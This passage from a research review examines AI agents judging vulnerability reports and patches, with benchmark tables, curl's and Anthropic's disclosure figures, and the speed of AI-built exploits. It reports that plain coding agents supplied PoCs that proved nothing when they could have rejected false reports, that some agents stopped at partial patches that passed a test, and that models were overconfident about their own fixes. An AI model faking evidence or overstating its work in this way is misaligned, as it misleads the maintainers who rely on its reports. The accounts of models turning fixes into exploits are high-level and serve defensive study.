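Only one published result on PrimeVul's pairs is far higher, the 64 per cent achieved by Wang and Huang's multi-agent system. The system first describes how the code is supposed to behave, which helps with the oracle problem, and then checks the code against that description.

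### Sorting real reports from false ones

In triage, the model checks whether a specific reported flaw is real. Static-analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program, produce many false alarms. In one Java example, a program stores a user's input in a table under one key, then builds a system command from a harmless value stored under another key. Two popular tools don't track which key holds which value, so they wrongly warn that the user could control the command.

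*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4 could dismiss false alerts. The test used 50 alerts from recent versions of five C and C++ projects, and people had judged 22 of the alerts to be false. When the model received the alert and the file in a single prompt, it identified 8 of the 22. As an agent that could search the repository, it identified 21 and wrongly dismissed only one real alert.

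This gain depended on the model looking something up, drawing a conclusion and then deciding what to look up next. When the researchers instead put the files that the agent had opened into a single prompt, the model again identified only 8 of the false alerts. Tools for running checks such as arithmetic mattered much less, and the agent still identified 20 without them. Many of the alerts, such as a warning that a variable is never used, were also easy to check by searching, so the result may not carry over to subtle flaws.

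The same agent did worse on real flaws in a set of artificial Java programs. It dismissed nearly all the false alarms, but also 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22 per cent). It dismissed almost none of the flaws that let a user inject commands or database queries, but about 80 per cent of those involving weak encryption or hashing, often as mere departures from good practice. Whether an outdated algorithm counts as a vulnerability depends on what the program has to protect, which may not be clear from the code.

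*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports 93 to 94 per cent accuracy for the best method on a company's own code, where most warnings concerned short passages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a more cautious design for warnings about Android kernel drivers. A model sets up the relevant code for analysis, and a conventional program-analysis tool determines whether the error can occur. When the model made that decision instead, it dismissed some real bugs.

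In all these studies, the warnings came from conventional tools, so the results don't compare a model's judgement with its own ability to find flaws. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it includes reports written by AI. It collected 96 real and 96 false bug reports about large programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, half from an AI bug-finder and half from people. Each agent had to produce a proof of concept (PoC) or reject the report, and could run anything to decide.

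Claude Code and Codex rarely rejected a bug report. For most false reports, they produced a proof of concept (PoC) that proved nothing, such as a separate program that imitated the suspected bug without using the real software. Zhao and colleagues then used the same models in AnyPoC, a system that divides the work among agents. One agent checks the report's facts, another writes the PoC, and a third reruns the PoC in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning.

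| System and model | False reports rejected (of 96) | Real reports with a valid PoC (of 96) | Real reports rejected (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 4 | 43 | 2 |
| AnyPoC, Opus 4.5 | 82 | 62 | 28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 14 | 47 | 9 |
| AnyPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex | 92 | 61 | 33 |

The plain agents seem to have treated the task as a demand for a PoC and supplied something that looked like one. They had the same models and the same freedom to run code, so they didn't fail for lack of ability or tools. Having a separate agent rerun the result appears to fix much of the problem, although AnyPoC also added the fact-checking step and roughly doubled the cost. Two runs of Claude Code cost about as much as AnyPoC but still left 132 of the 192 reports with only invalid PoCs.

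AnyPoC also wrongly rejected about a third of the real reports. The comparison slightly favours AnyPoC, because half the false reports were ones it had already rejected. But it did almost as well on the false reports written by people.

When real bugs are rare, even AnyPoC's low error rate leaves maintainers with false reports to sort out. The AI bug-finder produced 1,214 reports, of which 48 were real. At the rates in the table, plain Codex would pass about 1,000 false reports, while AnyPoC with the same model would pass about 50 false reports and 32 real ones.

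Models can also judge PoCs that other agents have written, and in one case did so better than a mechanical check. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model accepted 102 PoCs, three of them wrongly, and rejected seven of the run's 106 valid ones. A strict check that accepted a PoC only if the fixed program exited cleanly rejected 56 of the 106.

### Accepting and rejecting patches

Models that judge patches by reading them usually accept too many. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three models the patches that 35 agents had written for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw only the project's name, the issue and the patch. The table shows each judge's median error rates across the 35 agents, measured against the benchmark's tests.

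| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |

On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents more often than those from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 points. Stronger agents' mistakes may look more convincing. But unfair tests probably also cause a larger share of stronger agents' failures, so the judges may sometimes have been right to accept their patches.

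This can mislead a developer who uses a judge to compare two versions of an agent. All three judges rated Claude Opus 4.5 as 10 to 16 points better than Opus 4, but it was 4 points better on the tests.

Judges can also err towards rejection. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected a good deal of correct code on short, self-contained programming exercises, and rejected more when the prompt asked them to explain their judgments and propose corrections.

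Letting a reviewer run code does not make it reliable either. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django to review. The models could explore the repository and write and run their own tests. Every patch had passed SWE-bench's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

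| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (of 55): low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected (of 35): high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 26 | 25 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 | 4 |

These reviewers are useful only as a supplement to tests. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, Opus at medium effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83 to 91 per cent, and each review would cost less than ten cents.

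The models may also be better at judging patches than the table suggests. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong but decided that it didn't matter. That decision was sometimes defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test checked behaviour that the issue may not have required. Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the other 23.

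Opus 5.5 could reproduce much of the official Django fixes from memory, but this did not help it judge patches. It accepted 71 per cent of wrong patches in reviews that drew on those memories, compared with 46 per cent in other reviews. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but those bugs may also have been harder to judge.

The failed patches in the Django study had passed the ordinary tests, while Li's had not, so the Django patches were harder to catch. The difference between these error rates and Li's therefore doesn't measure how much execution helps. Neither study reports how well the judges themselves could fix the same bugs, so neither shows that judging is a model's weaker skill.

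### Picking the right patch from several

An agent that can't write a correct patch every time can write several and choose one, but the result depends on how well it chooses. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a test on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Three models each wrote one patch per task, and a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked one of the three.

| Way of choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
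| At random | 76.1% |
| Always take Claude Opus 4.5's patch | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's pick | 78.2% |
| A perfect pick | 84.4% |

At least one patch passed on 422 tasks (84.4 per cent), so a perfect judge would score 8.3 percentage points higher than a random choice. Gemini scored 2.1 points higher, a quarter of the possible gain. The remaining 6.2 points, called the selection gap, come from tasks where a correct patch existed but Gemini chose a wrong one.

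Gemini's choice usually made no difference, because all three patches passed or all three failed. The results imply that between 12 and 25 per cent of tasks had a mix of good and bad patches. If each of those tasks had one good patch, Gemini picked it about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. If each had two, Gemini picked a good one about three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for guessing. This suggests a limited ability to recognise a good patch.

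The gap doesn't show that a model judges patches worse than it writes them, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is an older model and wrote none of the patches. Team Atlanta's newer judge did better on security patches.

Developers can also train a model to score patches. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured how often such a verifier ranked a random good patch above a random bad one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The verifier did so 60 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on which model had written the patches, but it judged them only by features such as their size and the number of files they changed. A method that looked up how the patch-writing model had done on similar past tasks reached 78 to 85 per cent without any training, so an agent's record on similar tasks was apparently more useful than the features of its patch.

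### Writing a test that exposes the bug

A judge can support its verdict with a test. SWT-Bench (Mündler et al., 2024) adapts SWE-bench's tasks so that the agent reads the issue and writes a test instead of a fix. The test must fail on the buggy code and pass on the developers' fix (*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, 2026).

The second condition is harder to check in practice because no fix exists yet when the agent writes the test. Suppose an agent tests the photo program's sorting bug but gets the expected order wrong. Its test fails on the buggy program, as it should, but would also fail on a correctly fixed one. The agent can't tell from the first failure alone whether its test is correct.

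According to *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), 433 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have both a developers' fix and a suitable developers' test. Researchers can therefore fairly compare how well an agent writes patches and tests by scoring both on the same bug.

A patch can pass a valid test without fully fixing the issue. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes agents that were given a valid test for the bug and worked until it passed. The tests helped surprisingly little. Some agents stopped at a partial patch that passed the test but left the rest of the issue unresolved, even on issues they had solved without the test.

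The scoring can be unfair here too. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), which extends the format beyond Python, describes an agent that wrote four tests for a bug in Catch2, a C++ testing tool. All four failed before the fix and passed after it. But adding them changed the summary that Catch2 prints, which an older test compares with a saved copy, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Some real failures may be due to the issue's description rather than the agent. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) reports that simple additions to the description significantly improved the generated tests.

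### Confidence in their own fixes

An agent with unreliable judgement would still be helpful if it requested a review when it needed one. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A model wrote each patch. In a separate session, where it could read the repository but not run anything, the same model estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

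| Model | Patches that passed | Average confidence | Chance of ranking a good patch above a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

This benchmark's broken tasks may have made some good patches fail. But every model's confidence exceeded its success rate by at least 34 points, and unfair tests alone can't explain a gap that large.

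The last column shows that the models were about as confident in their bad patches as in their good ones. This is a worse problem than overconfidence, because a maintainer could correct for a model whose estimates were always 40 points too high. The models did slightly better when they made their estimates before any patch existed, perhaps because seeing a plausible patch raised their confidence, but the difference was within the range of chance.

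Telling reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one task, a library website failed to return a book identifier, and the patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. A reviewer without this instruction was 85 per cent confident in the patch. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier from the output, and was 25 per cent confident.

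Across all the tasks, this instruction lowered Claude's confidence by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on both, so its estimates were closer to the truth on average, but it was no better at picking out the bad patches. With only 100 tasks, Claude's improvement could be luck.

This study tested the same models on writing and judging the same patches, and their judgement was close to guesswork. But the models couldn't run the code when judging, and all three are about a year old. An agent can correct some of its optimism by rerunning the program, but some agents in CyberGym-E2E didn't do this.

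## Reports from deployed systems and open-source maintainers

Companies now run agents on software that people depend on, and some publish running totals of the results. Unlike benchmarks, these deployments show whether maintainers agree that a flaw matters and how long users wait for a fix. But people do much of the work, so a slow step may reflect a shortage of people rather than a weakness in the agents.

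### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic scans open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and has engaged six outside security firms to reproduce the findings. The table shows how many findings had reached each stage on two dates. The May figures in the two review rows cover only findings that the model rated high or critical in severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
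|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The May figures come from Anthropic's progress report and from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a mailing-list post that quoted the dashboard that week.

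By November, the firms had reviewed 17 per cent of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed. Most candidates were therefore unconfirmed because they had not yet been reviewed. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step", and the queue is growing. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

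There is also a backlog of confirmed findings. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic also says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

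Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 per cent in May. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure window, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had even asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason has since lost most of its force. All 1,596 of the reports from May were more than five months old by November, so even if every one of the 629 patches was for one of them, most would still be unpatched. (Some have probably turned out to be duplicates.)

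None of the three reasons concerns agents' ability to write patches. Patching goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic says the work went quickly because it didn't involve volunteer maintainers or coordinated disclosure. It doesn't report how many of the patches were correct, and laboratory tests suggest that a fair number would fail a stricter check. TNW (2026) reported that a newer service, which scans companies' code with Mythos 5, requires a person to approve every patch.

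Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, also places the bottleneck after the patch. In its Hacker News article *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), it writes that generating fixes "was never the bottleneck" and that disclosing them responsibly is. Athena, its system for collecting findings, has more than 40,000 findings in over 500 projects since June, and more than 2,000 patches. That is about one patch for every 20 findings, so the figures support Chainguard's claim only in part. However, many findings may not need a new patch. A large share affect only old versions of a program whose developers have already fixed the current one, and developers usually won't merge fixes into versions they have abandoned.

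The AI Cyber Challenge teams also set out to use their systems on real software. In DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), recorded after the final, the agency's director describes a further $1.4 million in prizes for applying the systems to critical infrastructure, paid in steps of $10,000 up to $200,000 per team. All the results DARPA cites in the podcast come from the contest.

### What the totals leave out

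A count of confirmed flaws is hard to interpret without the number of candidates that reviewers rejected. Anthropic's dashboard includes this number for its open-source scans, where the firms rejected 367 of 6,376 candidates. By May, the roughly 50 partner companies had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, but the figures for them don't include rejected candidates, so their engineers might have read 11,000 reports or 100,000. Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 bugs and considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's report doesn't state the rate.

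The public totals can also understate what the programme has achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without including them in those totals.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2 per cent includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix, for example because the program was never meant to withstand that kind of attack. Anthropic also prioritises the findings that look most serious, so the firms did not review a random sample. The 31,590 unreviewed candidates could be more or less accurate.

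Duplicate findings were common. Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 1,654 entries marked as duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck gives the duplicates as 4.4 per cent of all findings, but only the 7,349 findings in the ledger could have been marked as duplicates, and more than a fifth of them were. In November Anthropic lowered several of its totals because so many reports concerned the same bugs. Fuzzing researchers had run into the same problem years earlier.

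The number of patches is also in dispute. VulnCheck found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, against 629 on the dashboard. It also wrote that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The dashboard shows much more progress. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that it listed 421 patches in early September, so it had gained 208 by November. Cornelißen concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism holds up and some rests on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers, but the company's two records still differ by a factor of almost three. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them.

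Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than people do. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. In Anthropic's own May figures, reviewers agreed that 62.4 per cent of the findings rated high or critical were that serious. Part of this gap comes from which findings people review. If they mainly review those with the highest ratings, they will see many that Claude overrated and few that it underrated, even if its ratings are right on average. But maintainers receive the same selection of findings, so they have to correct the ratings whatever the cause.

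### How curl's reports changed

Maintainers' experience of receiving security reports is easiest to follow at curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on these reports throughout the year.

Many of those reports in 2025 were fabricated. Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examines one that attributed a crash that never happened to a function that did not exist, and included a made-up debugger session as proof. Because the evidence could be fake too, the team couldn't rely on its presence and had to reproduce everything.

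On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. It also moved its reporting to GitHub, but went back to its old platform, HackerOne, in March. The reports that arrived after that were far better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), posted in April, Stenberg wrote that invented reports were no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 per cent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the rise of AI reports. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI use.

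Asked on social media about the improvement, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, which supports his explanation. The end of the rewards may also have driven away people who submitted junk for money.

About five in six reports to curl don't describe a vulnerability, but people working largely without AI in 2024 did no better. This share alone therefore doesn't show that agents are worse than people at verifying what they find. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) reported that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, so if accuracy stays the same, the number of wrong reports also rises four to five times.

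### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

Several batches of findings from AI-assisted reviews show what the curl team rejects. The last column gives the number that curl accepted as vulnerabilities.

| Batch | Findings | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Review by a Trail of Bits engineer in cooperation with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

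The Trail of Bits figure comes from Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026, a week after the review, so curl may have accepted more of the 22 later. They also varied in severity, and the reviewer may not have considered all of them vulnerabilities.

The Mythos report on curl called its five findings "confirmed". According to its description of the method, the model had rechecked each candidate by reading the source code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that the curl team spent hours on the five and confirmed one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, and nearly all of those were real.

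OSS Scanner sends its findings to projects that sign up for it, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It is a way around Anthropic's own queue, but it passes the work of review to the maintainers. On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

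| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change requested in the last of these would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that introduced the reported vulnerability.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 per cent) were real defects, which is close to the 94.2 per cent on Anthropic's dashboard. Only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Much of the disagreement over how accurate these systems are comes from whether people count all real defects or only vulnerabilities.

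Of the findings from OSS Scanner, 80 per cent were bugs but not vulnerabilities, compared with about 43 per cent of all reports to curl earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because the curl team had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic's models had also rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity. And after decades of testing, curl has fewer serious flaws left to find than most projects.

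The agents' weakness in these results is more specific than the claim suggests. They rarely failed to show that something was wrong, but they failed to judge whether it mattered, which depends on curl's guarantees to its users and on how programs use it. Stenberg observes in the security posts on his blog that AI models often combine options in sequences that no real application would use. As with crashes from a faulty fuzzing harness, running such a sequence can prove that something goes wrong but not whether curl or the calling program is at fault.

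People find this judgement difficult too. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then retracted it as "just a bug", according to his email of April 18.

### Hours to assess, less time to fix

In the October talk, Stenberg says that each report takes hours to days to assess and that, once the team has confirmed a flaw, "the fix itself is usually quick". At curl, most of the effort goes into deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability rather than fixing it. Better reports take longer to assess, presumably because the team can dismiss an obviously made-up report quickly but has to work through a detailed and mostly correct argument.

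Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability can take much longer than fixing it, as a dispute over one curl bug shows. The bug made curl accept a website's certificate that it should have refused, but only for an address that starts with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system does not allow. The curl team fixed it and added tests in December 2025. The reporter wanted it listed as a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and appealed to MITRE, which oversees such disputes. MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons three times and agreed in June 2026, more than six months after the fix, that the bug was not a vulnerability.

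The talk also quotes an estimate of review costs from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, if each took half an hour of an engineer's time. The half hour is an assumption, and it is low for detailed reports, judging by curl's experience.

Stenberg's remark about quick fixes applies to people who know the code, and doesn't show that agents write good patches. Many of the OSS Scanner reports included a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Stenberg had written in May that AI tools can often suggest a patch, but that it usually isn't a complete fix. Eleven of the 41 bugs were still open when he described the results.

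A quick fix may also be incomplete. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who examine each new set of published fixes for omissions and for similar mistakes elsewhere. He doesn't say how many they find. Their work fits the theoretical point that rejecting a bad patch is much like finding a flaw, which agents have become very good at.

### When confirmation took only hours

curl's most serious flaw of the year took far less time to confirm than the minor ones. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher who had used OSS Scanner reported a memory error that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The report came with a complete demonstration that the team could run, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

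Users got the fix on 14 October, when curl released version 8.23.0 with patches for this flaw and twenty-one less serious ones (Stenberg, 2026). The team had brought the release forward by two weeks but didn't want to cause new problems by rushing. Confirming the flaw took only hours of the 29-day wait. One case can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that a good PoC lets maintainers confirm a flaw quickly when its consequences are obviously serious, and that long assessments mostly concern borderline flaws.

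Other delays at curl come from a lack of people. In July, the team accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts, because its members needed rest. A flaw that anyone else found on 1 July had to wait a month for review, however good the evidence was.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but hopes that outsiders will help assess findings and notice gaps in fixes before a release. However, attackers also learn of these flaws a little earlier.

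### Linux distributions and release schedules

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu Linux distribution, announced in September that it would release kernel updates every two weeks. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs, Canonical Changes to a Two-Week Stable* (2026) quotes its explanation that AI has made finding bugs "a highly automated engine" and that the number of CVEs has grown enormously. Canonical also aims to provide a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, well before the patch is ready.

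AI is only one cause of that growth. The kernel's developers now assign their own CVEs, and have given them to thousands of bugs because they consider almost any kernel bug a possible security problem. curl also assigns its own CVEs, but rejects more borderline cases than it used to. The same kind of finding could therefore count as a confirmed vulnerability in the kernel and as an ordinary bug in curl. An agent's confirmation rate depends partly on which project receives its reports, so rates from different programmes are a poor measure of which agent is better.

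At least one distributor, Red Hat, has kept its existing procedures. Its *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* says the company has no separate process for flaws found by AI and ranks them by severity, like any other flaws.

In *How to fix a bug in a fix* (2026), Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero divides patching into six stages: triage, writing the patch, testing it, review by partners such as mobile carriers, delivery to users, and activation, which may require a restart. Agents that verified findings and patches more reliably could shorten the first three stages but would do little to shorten the others. A carrier that takes two weeks to approve an update, for example, will take that long whether an agent or a person wrote the patch.

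Project Zero plans to cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). If the stages after testing take as long as they do now, the lost time will come out of triaging the bug and writing and testing the patch, when developers would otherwise discover that the patch is incomplete.

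## What it means for attackers and defenders

Attackers can use the same agents as maintainers, so the effect of a weakness in checking fixes depends on which side needs that skill more. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance, and they have not settled which side it favors. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

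### The case that attackers gain

An attacker needs only one exploit that works and finds out at once whether it does, while a defender needs a patch that closes every route to the flaw, breaks nothing else and reaches users. Mozilla's optimistic post *The zero-days are numbered* acknowledges that attackers have had the upper hand because "they only need to find one chink in the armor".

A wrong patch can help attackers. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a published patch as a roadmap to the bug. If the patch is incomplete, it can lead attackers to a bug that users wrongly believe is fixed. Stricter checks reject about a fifth of the best agents' apparently successful patches, and more on hard tasks, so maintainers would often release faulty fixes if they accepted such patches without further review.

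Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race that begins when a flaw becomes public:

share of systems open to attack = chance that an exploit exists × share of systems still unpatched

They fitted the model to older data, in which it typically took about 100 days for half of the affected systems to install a patch. The share open to attack rises to 41 per cent on day 55, because exploits appear faster than users update, and then falls to 8.5 per cent after a year. Their parameters also give the approximate effect of speeding up each step:

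| Change to the model | Highest share of systems open to attack |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 36% |
| Users install patches five times faster | 28% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 100% |

Lohn and Jackson conclude that automated exploit writing would help attackers more than automated patch writing would help defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either. Their model covers only the 22 per cent of flaws that became public before a patch existed. For the rest, writing patches faster would help even less.

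### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a published fix. WannaCry, the 2017 attack that spread through Windows computers, came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

One test measured how fast Anthropic's models could turn published fixes into exploits. Given the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Firefox users had waited a median of 19 days for the release containing each fix. These exploits worked against the engine alone, without the browser's other protections.

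For 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is secret, the model produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $2,000 each. Companies that use Microsoft's Autopatch service typically take seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of their devices, and force a restart only on day 11.

Weaker models can now do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, starting from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack.

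Real attacks are also fast. Of the flaws that attackers exploited, 71 per cent were first exploited within a week of disclosure, according to a report on the third quarter of 2026 by the security company Rapid7, cited in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The figure doesn't show how much of the speed comes from AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

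### Rumours and embargoes

Developers often agree to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, which is called an embargo. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, argues that agents have made embargoes much weaker. After OCaml developers shared a security fix for discussion, a website running the affected software received probes for the flaw within about ten minutes. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) includes his view that a release within a week or two would normally be reasonable.

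Madhavapeddy also found that an agent could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). This is one maintainer's experience, and a probe is only an attempt, but it fits the results of the CyberGym benchmark, where agents reproduce more than 80 per cent of the flaws from a short description. A rumour may contain less detail than those descriptions, but attackers can try many guesses.

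Keeping the bug report secret doesn't help much if the fix is public. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the company normally withholds detailed reports for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, but GLM 5.3 didn't need those reports. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. That is harder for open-source projects that develop and review code in public, and it would mean fewer outsiders could notice an incomplete patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster.

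Some fixes never reach a release. A project usually keeps its newest code in a main branch and maintains released versions separately, so someone has to copy each security fix to those versions. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca looked for projects that had fixed a flaw in the main branch but left it in the latest release. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi puts the number of results "in the thousands".

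The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Nisimi thinks they missed the last step because copying fixes is mostly manual work, and small teams put their time into features. Some had set up a label to trigger the copying automatically but never used it. Orca sells security products, and without the number of projects scanned, the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But these patches may be correct and still leave every user of the latest release exposed, and an agent that checked only the main branch would approve them.

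### The case that defenders gain

Defenders can scan a program before they release it, when no attacker has a copy. They also have its tests and know what it is meant to do. Mozilla scanned existing code with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla argues that attackers had an advantage when machines missed bugs that people could find, because an attacker could spend months of skilled work looking for just one. If machines can find all of those bugs cheaply, that advantage shrinks.

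Access to source code is a smaller advantage than it used to be. Everyone can read open-source code, and the Windows results show that agents can work without source code.

Some defenders also get the best models first, because Anthropic and OpenAI give them early access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts downloadable models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A six-month head start isn't long when updates are slow. In Lohn and Jackson's model, more than a third of systems still lack the patch six months after a flaw becomes public.

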